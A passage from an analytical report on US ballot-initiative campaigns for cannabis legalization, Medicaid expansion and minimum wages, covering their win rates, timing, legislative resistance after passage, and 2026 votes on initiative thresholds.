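Lee's decision cost him a lot of money, but it gave the donors information they could not have got from a poll. They learned that nearly half of California's voters would support legalization in an unfavorable year, and they learned which objections had worked against it.

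### The wins of 2012 and what followed

National support for legal cannabis had hardly changed when Colorado and Washington voted. Gallup measured it at 46% in October 2010 and 48% in November 2012. The campaigns benefited more from their choice of states and the texts of their measures, and possibly from the presidential election, than from any shift in opinion. Colorado's supporters raised $3.3 million, less than Proposition 19's supporters had, but they had a much smaller population to reach.

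A win in one state could quickly change donors' minds about another, as happened in Oregon. Its 2012 campaign to legalize cannabis raised less than $50,000 in cash and lost on the same day that voters in Colorado and Washington approved legalization. Two years later, supporters of a new and more detailed Oregon measure raised $9.2 million and got 56% of the vote. The better draft helped, but donors had also seen that legalization could pass.

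### Whether medical laws were a deliberate first step

Opponents argued from the beginning that medical cannabis was a disguise for full legalization. The leader of one anti-drug group called it "a wolf dressed in sheep's clothing." After Proposition 215 passed, Dennis Peron made the accusation easier to make by telling the *New York Times* that he believed all use was medical, except by children. Nadelmann and his allies denied that medical laws were a wedge, but the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* concludes that they turned out to be one.

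The sequence supports the Chronicle's view of the medical initiatives' effect. Of the 13 states that legalized adult-use cannabis by initiative, all but Ohio had already passed a medical initiative. The gap between the two votes ranged from four years in Massachusetts and Missouri to 20 in California. In the meantime, voters saw patients use cannabis without the consequences opponents had predicted. "People were using marijuana, and the world did not collapse," Ira Glasser, the former head of the ACLU, told the Chronicle.

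But this result doesn't prove that the movement planned it. The major donors disagreed about whether reform should go as far as legalization. Others in the movement plainly wanted legalization, and campaigners in Arizona and Nevada asked voters for it within a few years of the first medical laws. The coalition probably included both people who saw medical cannabis as a step toward legalization and people who thought it was enough.

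The leaders' denials are poor evidence either way, because the leaders would have had good reason to deny such a plan. Gallup found only 25% support for legalization in 1995, when 60% of Californians favored medical cannabis. Linking medical cannabis to legalization would have endangered Proposition 215.

South Dakota provides the clearest comparison because its voters decided on medical and adult-use cannabis on the same day in 2020. Medical cannabis got 70% and adult-use got 54%. A 16-point gap gives a campaign a clear reason to start with the more popular proposal, whatever it plans to propose next.

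States that legalized medical cannabis didn't always go on to legalize adult use. Of the 19 states that created medical programs by initiative, 12 later legalized adult-use cannabis the same way. Utah and Nebraska have never voted on adult use. In Arkansas, Florida, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota, the most recent attempt failed. Oklahoma's got the least support, 38% in 2023, five years after 57% of voters had approved medical cannabis. The state's medical law required a doctor's approval but was otherwise fairly permissive, so some residents may have seen little need for an adult-use law.

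### Choosing the election date

The results loosely support the cannabis donors' preference for presidential years. From 2010 through 2024, voters approved nine of 14 adult-use initiatives in presidential years and four of nine in midterms, though all three failed in 2024, a presidential year. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the date because donors saved some of their strongest states, including California, for presidential elections.

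Measures that returned to the ballot are a better test of the donors' theory that presidential years help. Support for adult-use cannabis in South Dakota fell from 54% in 2020 to 47% in the 2022 midterm, as the theory would predict, but fell again to 44% in 2024, a presidential year. In Oregon, legalization did nine points better in a midterm than in the previous presidential election. A measure's text, the campaign's budget and local opinion could easily matter more than the election date.

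Medicaid campaigners' seven wins came in an odd-numbered year, two midterms and two summer primaries, never in a presidential general election. Campaigners didn't always choose these dates, because governors in Missouri and Oklahoma can decide when an initiative goes to voters.

Oklahoma's Medicaid amendment passed by about one percentage point at the June 30, 2020, primary, but that doesn't show that the primary was a better choice than the November election. The margin was so small that many things, including the date, could have changed the result. A November vote would have brought out more young and occasional voters, who might have helped the measure, but also many more Republicans voting for President Trump.

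Three other Oklahoma votes away from a November election had very different outcomes:

| Measure | Date | Votes cast | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cannabis | June 2018 primary | 893,000 | 57% |
| Adult-use cannabis | March 2023 special election | 566,000 | 38% |
| $15 minimum wage | June 2026 primary | 630,000 | 44.6% |

The medical measure drew the most voters and did best, but it was also the most popular idea of the three. A governor who controls the election date can also hurt a campaign by making it wait. The wage question reached the ballot after nearly three years of work, according to *Oklahomans to decide on $15 minimum wage* (Siatkowski, 2026). Supporters had to keep their coalition together for almost two of those years after submitting their signatures.

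### How each sequence slowed

Each win left the Medicaid campaigns with fewer states to target. After South Dakota's vote, only Florida and Wyoming could still expand Medicaid by initiative, and both had rules that had already kept the Fairness Project away. Public support for expansion may have been as strong as ever in the other nine states that hadn't expanded, but voters there had no way to put it on the ballot themselves.

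Campaigns to raise the minimum wage began to lose when they asked for more. Voters had approved every state measure to raise it from 1998 through 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *California, Massachusetts become first states to reject minimum wage increase ballot measures* (2024). California's proposal to raise its minimum from $16 to $18, the highest ever put to a statewide vote, lost by less than two points. The Massachusetts measure, which also failed, concerned only tipped workers, whom employers may pay less than the standard minimum. Restaurants fought it heavily, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A review of key 2024 ballot measures* (2024).

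On the same day, Alaska and Missouri approved a $15 minimum wage, and Arizona rejected a proposal from its legislature to lower the minimum for tipped workers, so voters had not turned against higher wages in general. Oklahoma's defeat in 2026 is harder to dismiss because $15 had passed in other conservative states. But Oklahoma started from a much lower wage, and business groups attacked several details of the measure. The Tulsa Regional Chamber, quoted in KRMG's *Oklahomans vote "No" to State Question 832* (2026), objected to yearly increases tied to national inflation instead of conditions in Oklahoma.

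Wage campaigns also have few new states left. About 20 states still use the federal minimum of $7.25, and only five of them, all conservative, have a working initiative process: Idaho, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. Campaigners can return to states with higher minimums, but they will have to persuade voters that $15 is no longer enough.

The change was sharpest for cannabis. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, the Tax Policy Center counted 13 wins and four losses for adult-use measures since 2012. It expected most of the five states voting that November to approve legalization too, but only Maryland and Missouri did. From that election through 2024, three measures passed and seven failed, including Florida's, although a majority voted for it.

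National support for legalization held at 68% in 2022 and rose to 70% in 2023, but campaigners had run out of liberal states that allow ballot initiatives. Ballotpedia sorted adult-use measures since 2010 by how each state had voted in the previous three presidential elections. Voters approved eight of nine measures in Democratic states and four of 13 in Republican ones.

More money didn't overcome this. Supporters in Arkansas raised $14.1 million in 2022, six times as much as their opponents, and got 44% of the vote. Supporters in Oklahoma raised $5 million against their opponents' $280,000 and got a smaller share. In North Dakota, opponents reported no contributions in 2024, and legalization still lost for the third time, though its share of the vote had risen with each attempt.

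South Dakota doesn't fit the explanation that the program simply reached harder states, because a majority there had voted for legalization in 2020. In 2022 opponents raised nearly three times as much as supporters, which may explain that year's loss. But in 2024 supporters had three times as much as opponents and received an even smaller share of the vote. Medical cannabis had gone on sale in the meantime, and some voters may have thought that was enough.

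By 2026 the remaining campaigns were struggling to reach the ballot. A Nebraska drive for adult-use cannabis, begun in late summer 2025, didn't submit enough signatures, according to *Drugs on the Ballot* from Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law. Opponents of cannabis were more successful at getting measures on the ballot. Massachusetts's measure was the first initiative anywhere to seek repeal of a legalization law that voters had passed, according to Ballotpedia, and Idaho's legislature asked voters to give it the sole power to legalize cannabis. Voters rejected both measures, but supporters of legalization spent the election defending what they already had.

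## What happened to the laws after voters passed them

Officials resisted Medicaid expansion in five of the seven states where voters approved it, and state supreme courts threw out two of the cannabis measures that passed in 2020. All seven Medicaid expansions eventually took effect, but some of the cannabis and sick leave laws were never restored.

### Delay in Maine

Maine's 2017 initiative gave the state until April 3, 2018, to send its Medicaid expansion plan to the federal government and until July 2 to begin coverage. Governor Paul LePage let both dates pass. He said legislators first had to fund the state's share of the cost without raising taxes or using the rainy day fund. They passed a bill to pay for it with surplus funds and tobacco settlement money, and he vetoed it.

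Maine Equal Justice Partners, a legal aid group that had campaigned for the initiative, sued. In June a judge ordered the administration to file the plan, and after an appeal it did so in September. LePage then wrote to federal officials asking them to reject it. The dispute ended only because he left office. His successor, Janet Mills, ordered the expansion to go ahead on January 3, 2019, the day after her inauguration.

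An estimated 70,000 people had waited six months longer than the law allowed. Federal officials later approved coverage dating back to July 2018, which let Medicaid pay some old bills but didn't help people who had gone without treatment. Maine's adult-use cannabis law had an even slower start under the same governor. Voters approved it in November 2016, but the first shops didn't open until October 2020.

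### Utah's replacement law

Utah's Proposition 3 would have covered about 150,000 people starting April 1, 2019. That February, legislators replaced it with Senate Bill 96, which covered only people below the poverty line, allowed the state to cap enrollment and added a work requirement. The bill kept the sales tax increase that voters had approved to pay for the full expansion.

Supporters of the bill said the tax would eventually fall short of the program's cost. They also pointed out that people just above the poverty line could already buy subsidized private insurance. But the smaller program received a lower federal match, so Utah paid more per person. For someone whose care cost $6,000 a year, the state paid $1,920 instead of $600.

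Legislators had expected the Trump administration to grant the 90% rate for a partial expansion, but it refused that summer. Under the bill's fallback provision, Utah expanded Medicaid fully on January 1, 2020. The expansion included a work requirement, which the state suspended a few months later because of the pandemic. People with incomes between 100% and 138% of the poverty line got their coverage nine months late. They got it mainly because of a federal funding rule, since state law would have allowed the legislature to keep the narrower version.

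In September 2018, Michigan's legislature adopted a proposed initiative for a $12 minimum wage by 2022, which kept the question off the ballot. In December, after the election, it postponed the $12 wage until 2030. The state supreme court ruled in 2024 that legislators couldn't adopt an initiative and then weaken it in the same session, but by then workers had gone without the higher wage for years.

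### Missouri's refusal to pay

Missouri's 2020 amendment required coverage to start on July 1, 2021. Governor Mike Parson had opposed the amendment but requested money to fund it in his budget. Legislators removed the money, some arguing that their districts had voted no, and in May Parson withdrew the state's plan.

Three women who would have qualified for coverage sued. A trial judge ruled against them, holding that the whole amendment was invalid because it forced the legislature to spend money without providing any. On July 22, 2021, the Missouri Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Doyle v. Tidball*. It reasoned that the amendment only changed who was eligible for Medicaid. The legislature had already appropriated money for Medicaid and had not barred the state from spending it on the new group, so the state had to enroll them on the same terms as everyone else.

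The state began processing applications in October and backdated coverage to July. About 275,000 people stood to benefit. The ruling kept the amendment in force, but it rested partly on how legislators had worded that year's budget, and different wording might have made the case harder.

### South Dakota's lost cannabis amendment

An amendment can still fail in court. South Dakotans approved Amendment A, which legalized adult-use cannabis, with 54% of the vote in November 2020. A county sheriff and the head of the state highway patrol sued to overturn it. Governor Kristi Noem, who had opposed the measure, had directed the patrol chief to sue, and the state paid part of the cost.

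The South Dakota Supreme Court struck down Amendment A by four votes to one in *Thom v. Barnett*, a year after voters passed it. Since 2018, when voters approved the rule, the state constitution has limited each amendment to one subject. The court found three in Amendment A, because it legalized adult-use cannabis and also required the legislature to pass laws on medical cannabis and hemp. Legal adult-use sales never began under the amendment. A separate medical cannabis statute that voters passed on the same day remained law.

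To avoid another lawsuit after the ruling, the sponsors of the 2022 measure left out licensing and taxes and proposed little more than legal possession and home growing. The narrower text doesn't fully explain why the measure lost, since opponents outspent the sponsors that year, but it meant sponsors could no longer promise the regulated, taxed market that had helped win over doubtful voters in other states.

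### The repeal of Missouri's sick leave

Missouri's Proposition A passed in November 2024 with nearly 58% of the vote. It raised the minimum wage to $15, tied later increases to inflation, and gave workers an hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours worked. Business groups challenged the election result, and the state supreme court upheld it in April 2025. Workers began earning leave on May 1.

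Because Proposition A was a statute, legislators could undo it with an ordinary bill. They passed one that same month, and Governor Mike Kehoe signed it in July, calling the requirements costly for employers. The sick leave requirement ended on August 28, less than four months after it began. Supporters estimated that the law had extended sick leave to more than 700,000 workers.

The bill left the increase to $15 in place but removed the link to inflation. Nobody's pay fell, so the change is easy to overlook, but if prices rise by 3% a year, $15 in five years will buy only what $12.94 buys now. In 2025 Nebraska's legislature also narrowed the sick leave law its voters had passed the year before, exempting the smallest employers.

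### What constitutional amendments protected

After the trouble in Maine and Utah, the Medicaid campaigns switched from statutes to constitutional amendments. The time between the vote and the start of coverage gives a rough idea of how much difference this made:

| State | Type of measure | Coverage began | Months after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Statute | January 2019 | 14 |
| Idaho | Statute | January 2020 | 14 |
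| Utah | Statute | January 2020 (in full) | 14 |
| Nebraska | Statute | October 2020 | 23 |
| Oklahoma | Amendment | July 2021 | 12 |
| Missouri | Amendment | October 2021 | 14 |
| South Dakota | Amendment | July 2023 | 8 |

States implemented Medicaid expansion somewhat faster when voters passed it as a constitutional amendment rather than a statute, but the difference is too small to prove much with seven states. Missouri's amendment took as long as Maine's statute. Amendments made a clearer difference later, because legislators who wanted to cut back the expansion had to win a statewide vote first.

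Campaigns still needed money after the election, even when they had passed constitutional amendments. Campaigners in Missouri had to sue, and a program that spends everything by election day can't pay for lawyers or for organizers to watch the legislature. Wage campaigners did not consistently follow the Medicaid campaigns in using amendments. Missouri's wage sponsors chose a statute in 2024, three years after legislators there tried to withhold funding from a constitutional amendment.

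### Raising the bar for initiatives

Once campaigners began putting policies into state constitutions, legislators had a stronger reason to make constitutions harder to amend. Some also tried to make it harder for initiatives to qualify for the ballot. In 2021, Idaho's legislature passed a law requiring signatures from all 35 legislative districts instead of 18, which would have let any one district block an initiative. Reclaim Idaho, the group behind the state's Medicaid campaign, sued, and the state supreme court struck down the law that August.

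The Fairness Project announced its $5 million defense fund two months later. South Dakota shows why a group formed to pass policies would spend money on defense. In June 2022, the Fairness Project helped defeat Amendment C there, which would have required 60% approval for measures that raised taxes or fees or committed the state to spending more than $10 million. Medicaid expansion passed that November with 56%, so, as Dakota Free Press' *Amendment D* (2022) pointed out, it would have failed under the proposed rule.

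Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, backed Amendment C, and its sponsors said it would protect taxpayers from tax increases approved by a bare majority. In Ohio the following year, legislators proposed a 60% requirement for constitutional amendments and said it would keep wealthy outside interests from buying their way into the constitution. Richard Uihlein, a billionaire who lives in Illinois, gave most of the official campaign's money. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, told a Republican audience that the proposal was entirely about stopping an abortion rights amendment on that November's ballot. Ohioans rejected the 60% requirement in August 2023, then approved the abortion amendment in November with just under 57% of the vote, which would have fallen short of the proposed threshold.

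A better argument for a higher threshold than LaRose's is that a constitution sets the terms for every later law, and a narrow majority on one day can put detailed policy there that is very hard to correct. Pat Tisdale, a South Dakota voter quoted in *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* (Wetsch, 2026), said of the state's constitution, "I don't think it should be changed at the drop of a hat." But when legislators repeal initiated statutes, they give sponsors a reason to use amendments instead, and the argument doesn't support proposals that would also raise the threshold for ordinary initiated laws.

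Voters have mostly rejected proposals to raise the bar:

| Date | State | Proposed requirement | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | South Dakota | 55% for constitutional amendments | 46% |
| June 2022 | South Dakota | 60% for certain tax and spending measures | 33% |
| November 2022 | Arkansas | 60% for amendments and initiated statutes | 41% |
| November 2022 | Arizona | 60% for measures that approve taxes | 50.7% (passed) |
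| August 2023 | Ohio | 60% for constitutional amendments | 43% |
| August 2026 | Missouri | A majority in every congressional district for initiated amendments | 20% |
| November 2026 | South Dakota | 60% for constitutional amendments | 42% |
| November 2026 | Utah | 60% for initiatives that raise taxes | 38% (early count) |

South Dakota's figures come from *Voters Nix Two Legislative Attacks on Direct Democracy, Approve Two Less Important* (Heidelberger, 2026). North Dakota voters also rejected a 60% rule for constitutional initiatives in November 2026, according to Winger, who edits an election law newsletter. Arizona's requirement passed with a smaller share of the vote than the threshold it set.

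### Utah and Missouri in November 2026

Utah's Amendment B would have set a vote threshold high enough to block the state's 2018 Medicaid initiative, which raised the sales tax and passed with 53%. The sponsor, Senator Lincoln Fillmore, said he wanted to protect families already struggling to make ends meet (Gehrke, 2026, *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state*). An outside group spent heavily against the amendment, and the early count on election night had it losing 62% to 38%.

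Legislative leaders had argued that Amendment B would keep cities from outvoting rural areas, but many rural voters opposed it. Schott (2026), in *4 in 10 Utah Republicans voted against Amendment B*, estimates that about 190,000 Republicans voted no and that they made up more than two-thirds of the opposition in eight rural counties. The exact numbers can't be known because ballots are secret, but a proposal can't lose by that much in Utah unless many Republicans vote against it.

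Missouri's voters went further. Nearly 60% approved Amendment 6, an initiative that restricts how the legislature can change statutes and constitutional amendments passed by citizens. Legislators now need 80% of each chamber and then the voters' approval, according to Stella (2026), in *Missouri voters enact landmark direct democracy protections after GOP crackdown*. The 80% threshold is 131 of 163 representatives and 28 of 34 senators. Republicans held roughly 70% of the seats in each chamber when they repealed Proposition A's sick leave, so under this rule they could not have done it alone.

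Amendment 6 also lets courts rewrite misleading ballot language and bars legislators from arbitrarily weakening the initiative process. Organizers traced their campaign to 2011, when legislators weakened a voter-approved law on puppy mills. Lieutenant Governor David Wasinger told a radio station in November that he expected a court challenge to the amendment.

Such a strict rule also protects badly drafted initiatives, and the sponsors of a flawed statute may have to wait for another election to fix it. Arizona has a milder version, which voters adopted in 1998 after legislators had undermined the 1996 drug initiative that John Sperling helped pay for. Legislators there can amend an initiative without another public vote if three-quarters of each chamber agree and the change furthers the purpose of the original law. They couldn't lower the minimum wage for tipped workers on their own in 2024,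 so they had to ask voters, who refused.

### The cannabis votes in Massachusetts and Idaho

Question 8 in Massachusetts would have ended adult-use cannabis sales and home growing ten years after voters legalized them. Medical sales would have continued, and adults could still have possessed up to an ounce. Voters rejected the measure by 75.6% to 24.4%, according to the near-final count in NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026).

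Smart Approaches to Marijuana (SAM) Action led and largely funded the repeal campaign, and the two sides together spent nearly $6.5 million, according to Ruiz-Macias (2026) in *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*. SAM Action is the political arm of the Virginia-based nonprofit that had led much of the opposition to California's Proposition 64. It had put in more than $3 million by mid-September, according to NORML's *The Next Attack on Legal Marijuana Is Here* (2026). Lisinski (2026), in *Deep-pocketed donors flood the ballot-question field with cash*, used campaign finance reports to identify the cannabis industry as the main financial opponent of repeal.

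NORML objected that SAM Action's money came from out of state and from donors it didn't name. Critics make the same complaint about the Fairness Project.

Supporters of repeal had a serious public health argument, which Ferland (2026), in *Question 8 marijuana repeal*, described as centered on teenagers. Cannabis is several times stronger than it was in the 1990s, and the companies that sell it profit most from heavy users. A 2017 review by the National Academies of Sciences, *The Health Effects of Cannabis and Cannabinoids*, found substantial evidence linking cannabis use to schizophrenia and other psychoses, with the highest risk among the heaviest users. On this view, legal possession could protect users from arrest without allowing an industry to promote the drug.

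Opponents of repeal answered that closing the shops would eliminate jobs and send customers back to illegal sellers, who don't test their products or check anyone's age. Most studies have found little change in teenagers' cannabis use after legalization, which is less alarming than supporters of repeal implied. The current rules on product strength and advertising may still be inadequate, but voters could only choose between keeping the shops and closing them.

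The political establishment had also changed sides. Angell counted 62 state lawmakers of both parties against repeal, including the leaders of both chambers. NORML's deputy director, Paul Armentano, said the result proved that more Massachusetts voters support legalization now than in 2016, when it won 54% of the vote. That is probably true, but the two votes aren't directly comparable, because some people who opposed legalization in 2016 may have voted against repeal only to avoid shutting down licensed businesses and losing the tax revenue. SAM celebrated more than half a million votes for repeal and called the result a beginning, according to *How to Lose 3 to 1 and Call It a Win* (Hasse, 2026).

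Idaho's HJR 4 would have kept citizens from using an initiative to legalize cannabis, which the state bans even for medical use (Winger, 2026, *Idaho Voters Defeat Constitutional Amendment That Would Have Prohibited Using the Initiative*). Voters rejected the amendment. Angell reported that it was losing 72% to 28% with about 16% of ballots counted, so the final margin may differ. A person could oppose cannabis and still want to keep the right to vote on it, so the result doesn't necessarily show support for legalization.

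### Federal changes to Medicaid

State constitutions can't protect an expansion from Congress. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, kept the 90% federal match but changed the eligibility rules. By January 1, 2027, most states must require adults covered by the expansion to work, study, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. The federal government may give some states until the end of 2028 to comply. Those exempt include parents of children aged 13 or younger and people with serious health conditions. States must also check the eligibility of adults covered by the expansion every six months instead of once a year.

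Supporters of the work requirement say that people who can work should do so in return for public coverage, and that the program should give priority to those who can't. Opponents mainly object that people lose coverage because of the paperwork. When Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their insurance within months, and researchers found no increase in employment. The Congressional Budget Office expects the national requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

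The new federal requirement conflicts with the clause in Oklahoma's and Missouri's amendments that bans extra conditions on people covered by the expansion. The drafters wrote the clause to restrain state legislators, and it could not bind Congress. A state that covers someone who hasn't met the requirement may have to pay the whole cost itself, so even Missouri legislators who support expansion have a practical reason to want the clause removed.

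The act also limits a common way for states to pay their share of Medicaid costs. Many states tax hospitals and use the money to draw federal funds, much of which returns to the hospitals. In states that have expanded Medicaid, the maximum tax will fall in steps from 6% of hospitals' revenue to 3.5% by 2032. This could strain state budgets, and it makes expansion less valuable to the hospitals that helped pay for several of the ballot campaigns.

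In 2025 Congress considered cutting the 90% share of Medicaid expansion costs that the federal government pays, and it could do so later. Utah has a law that would automatically end its expansion if that happened. South Dakota's legislature couldn't pass such a law because expansion is in the state constitution, so in November 2026 it had to ask voters to approve Amendment I, which would have removed the requirement if the federal share fell below 90%.

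In the South Dakota Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet* (2026), the attorney general wrote that the measure would end coverage if the federal match dropped, but the sponsors wrote that coverage "would NOT automatically end" and that legislators and voters could then decide whether to continue it. The sponsors compared the federal government to a company that raises its price after the customer has signed up. Every ten points of cost shifted to the state would require another $36 million a year, so a cut in the match from 90% to 50% would cost the state about $144 million a year. The sponsors argued that this money might have to come from schools or nursing homes.

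That is a reasonable worry for a small state, and voters had approved expansion in 2022 expecting the federal government to pay 90% of the cost. Opponents replied that about 30,000 people could lose their insurance because of a decision made in Washington. Nearly 56% of voters rejected the amendment, according to News Radio KOTA's *Statewide Amendment Results* (2026), almost exactly the share that had approved expansion four years earlier.

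Tim Rave, a former Republican legislator who heads the state's association of health care organizations, said the result showed that most South Dakotans still supported expansion and "just don't want to mess with it." His members have money at stake, but the two votes support his claim. Dakota Free Press' *Health Care Lobbyists to Legislature* (2026) also quotes Deb Fischer-Clemens, the nurse who led the opposition. She hoped lawmakers would move on, and said her side would be watching in case they didn't.

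## What the record proves about the method

Medicaid expansion, higher minimum wages and medical cannabis won far more often than citizens' measures usually do, but adult-use cannabis did not. These win rates are hard to interpret because the programs mostly entered states where they expected to win.

### Win rates

| Type of measure | Period | Passed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid expansion | 2017–2022 | 7 of 8 | 88% |
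| Medical cannabis | 1996–2024 | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| Higher minimum wage | 2016–2026 | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Adult-use cannabis | 2002–2024 | 14 of 29 | 48% |
| All citizens' measures | 2010–2024 | 242 of 467 | 52% |

The last row combines figures from Ballotpedia's *Initiative frequency and success throughout the decades*, which counts veto referendums along with initiatives. The long-run approval rate for such measures is lower, at 41% since 1904. The Initiative & Referendum Institute's *Overview of Initiative Use, 1900-2021* (2022) gives 42% for initiatives alone. The cannabis rows count as wins two measures that courts later struck down, and as losses two Florida measures that won a majority but missed the required 60%.

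If each Medicaid measure had had the ordinary initiative's 52% chance of passing, seven or more wins in eight votes would have happened less than one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the ordinary initiative is a low standard, because many of the 467 measures had sponsors with little money and no polling. Adult-use cannabis campaigns usually had both money and polling, yet since 2010 they have won 14 of 26 votes (54%), hardly better than average.

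Minimum wages allow a more useful comparison, because states were voting on them long before the Fairness Project existed. Campaigns won 18 of 20 votes between 1996 and the group's launch. The Washington Times (2014) reported five wins in five in November 2014, a year before the union put up its money. Minimum wage measures were therefore already winning without a national organization of this kind. The win rate has since fallen from 90% to 77%, but that doesn't mean the group's help was harmful, because it didn't back all 13 of the later measures and several asked for much higher wages than earlier ones had.

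Organizers' own tallies can't prove that the method works. The Ballot Initiative Strategy Center's *Progress by Ballot Measure* lists Medicaid expansion, wage increases and cannabis legalization among the movement's gains, and describes the defeat of a 2025 voter ID measure in Maine as a "resounding victory." The Fairness Project also counts defeats of measures it opposed. These lists fairly record what a group worked on, but calculating a win rate also requires its losses and the campaigns it considered and turned down.

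### How choosing states affects the win rate

Suppose support for a measure falls by an average of five points between the first poll and the election, whatever the campaign does. The change varies from state to state, with a standard deviation of five points, so in about two-thirds of states the fall is between zero and ten. The chance of winning a simple majority then depends on where the measure started:

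| Support in the first poll | Chance of winning if campaigning adds nothing | Chance of winning if campaigning adds three points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 95% |
| 55% | 50% | 73% |
| 50% | 16% | 34% |

A program that entered only states polling at 60% would win 84% of its ballot measures even if its campaigns had no effect. A program that entered equal numbers of all three kinds of state would win half, about the same share as citizens' measures in general. The five-point fall in support is an assumption and may be low, since support in Idaho and Utah ended about ten points below early polls on related questions.

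Three extra points matter a lot in a close race, but they would barely show in the program's record. In eight states that start at 60%, the useless campaign wins 6.7 of the eight votes on average and the effective one wins 7.6. The Medicaid campaigns won seven. The useless campaign has a 38% chance of winning exactly that many and the effective one 30%, so the result fits either almost equally well.

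Good campaigning would be easiest to detect in states where support starts near 50% or 55%, but a careful program avoids those states. The better a program chooses its states, the less its win rate can be used to judge its advertising and canvassing. It could learn more by sending mail or canvassers to randomly selected precincts and comparing the votes there with votes in the other precincts.

Selection can't explain everything the programs did. A measure needs a draft and signatures to reach the ballot, and in Utah the Fairness Project paid for nearly all of the campaign. In Oklahoma, Medicaid expansion won by about 6,500 votes, so a campaign that changed the votes of even half a percent of voters would have decided the result. The evidence that the money put these questions on the ballot is much stronger than the evidence that it changed how people voted.

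### Medicaid expansion and the presidential vote

Supporters often point out that Medicaid expansion won in states that Democrats lose badly. This table compares each measure with the Democratic candidate's share in the most recent presidential election, which was 2020 for South Dakota and 2016 for the others:

| State | Medicaid expansion | Democrat for president | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
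| Idaho | 60.6% | 27.5% | 33 |
| Utah | 53.3% | 27.5% | 26 |
| Oklahoma | 50.5% | 28.9% | 22 |
| South Dakota | 56.2% | 35.6% | 21 |
| Nebraska | 53.6% | 33.7% | 20 |
| Missouri | 53.3% | 38.1% | 15 |
| Montana (failed) | 47.3% | 35.7% | 12 |
| Maine | 59.0% | 47.8% | 11 |

The average difference is 20 points. Utah's difference is inflated because Evan McMullin, an independent conservative, took more than a fifth of the vote there in 2016, and some of those votes might otherwise have gone to Hillary Clinton.

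Rocco (2020), in *Direct Democracy and the Fate of Medicaid Expansion*, made the same comparison by county for the six states that had approved expansion by ballot measure by then. Expansion got a larger share of the vote than Clinton had in all but eight of their roughly 370 counties. In Idaho, Maine and Utah, it also got a larger share than the winner of the presidential race. (Rocco describes this as a wider margin, which is true only of Maine.) Party still mattered, since counties that had given Clinton more support also tended to give expansion more.

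His six states leave out Montana, the only state where expansion lost. Montana's measure ran further ahead of Clinton than Maine's did, so outpolling a Democrat doesn't prove that a campaign was good. The gap mainly reflects how much more popular the policy was than the party, and it can be large where Democrats are very unpopular.

Matsa and Miller (2019), in *Who Votes for Medicaid Expansion?*, looked for other causes by analyzing how areas of Maine voted in 2017, accounting for differences in education. Areas with more uninsured people who would qualify tended to vote yes, and areas with more high earners tended to vote no. Support was also higher where hospitals employed more people, but lower where there were more of the other health professionals whose incomes expansion might reduce. The hospital finding fits the campaigns' experience of hospitals as allies. But the study compares places,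 so it can't show whether the yes votes came from hospital workers or their neighbors.

Matsa and Miller then used the Maine results to model a vote in each of the 18 states still without expansion, and predicted that it would pass in five. Six of the 18 have since voted, and all six approved expansion, so the model was wrong about at least one.

That is the closest these studies come to suggesting that the campaigns did better than local conditions would predict. It is weak evidence, because opinion may have changed after 2017 and a small, mostly rural New England state may be a poor guide to Oklahoma. The model also could not account for organizers choosing which states voted.

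### Whether voters favor redistribution

For *Majority Rules 2025* (2025), Arizona State University's Center for Work & Democracy gathered data on every state initiative over 15 years. It concluded that voters "consistently support policies that equalize rights, resources, and decision-making power," and found that measures redistributing wealth from the rich were the most popular.

Selection affects this finding too, because sponsors tend to put redistributive measures on the ballot where and when they poll well, and voters never vote on the ones sponsors abandon. Researchers also have to decide which measures count as equalizing, and the center has its own view of initiatives, which it describes as part of a "struggle for popular democracy." The finding is good evidence that many such measures can win, but not that the next one will. In 2024 Oregon voters rejected a higher minimum tax on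 large corporations that would have paid for a rebate to residents, as The Christian Science Monitor reported.

Two writers read the November 2026 election results very differently. David Weigel of Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026), wrote that Democrats swept Republicans while "a host of liberal ballot initiatives failed and conservative proposals passed." Ben Case, who writes about initiatives for the Arizona State center, was more hopeful in Jacobin's *What Ballot Measures Told Us About America* (2026). He thought the votes suggested that organizers can win people over to economic and social justice together.

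Both accounts fit the idea that voters judge policies separately from parties. Medicaid campaigners relied on this when Democrats were losing in their states. In 2026 it hurt progressive measures even though Democrats were winning.

### States with and without initiatives

The programs' win rates leave out states where no measure reached the ballot. Comparing states that allow initiatives with states that don't is a better way to judge how much ballot measures add, although it shows the effect of the initiative process rather than of any one group's work.

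*Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler, 2019) estimated the minimum wage that residents of each state wanted and compared it with the one they had. Because both figures were in dollars, the paper could measure the gap between policy and opinion, while most earlier research could show only that more liberal states tend to have more liberal laws. The gap was substantially smaller in states with direct democracy. A Concord Monitor article on the study also cited research from the same period, which found that lawmakers of both parties govern more conservatively than their constituents want.

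The result supports the programs' premise that initiatives can correct a legislature that ignores its voters. But states with initiatives are disproportionately in the West and differ from others in many ways, so the initiative process may not have caused the whole difference. Initiatives can also work without a vote, as when legislators in California and Massachusetts raised the minimum wage to keep an initiative off the ballot.

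Medicaid allows a similar comparison. Of the 19 states that had not expanded Medicaid in November 2017, ten allowed ballot initiatives and nine did not. Seven of the ten have since expanded it by popular vote. Of the other nine, Virginia's legislature expanded it in 2018 and North Carolina's in 2023, and the rest have not. If the ten had expanded at the same rate as the nine, only about two would have done so by now.

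By that estimate, initiatives account for about five expansions. The true number could be lower, because most of the nine are Southern states, where opposition was probably stronger. The estimate is still better evidence than a win rate of seven in eight, because it takes into account what happened in states where nobody could hold a campaign.

### Turnout and candidates

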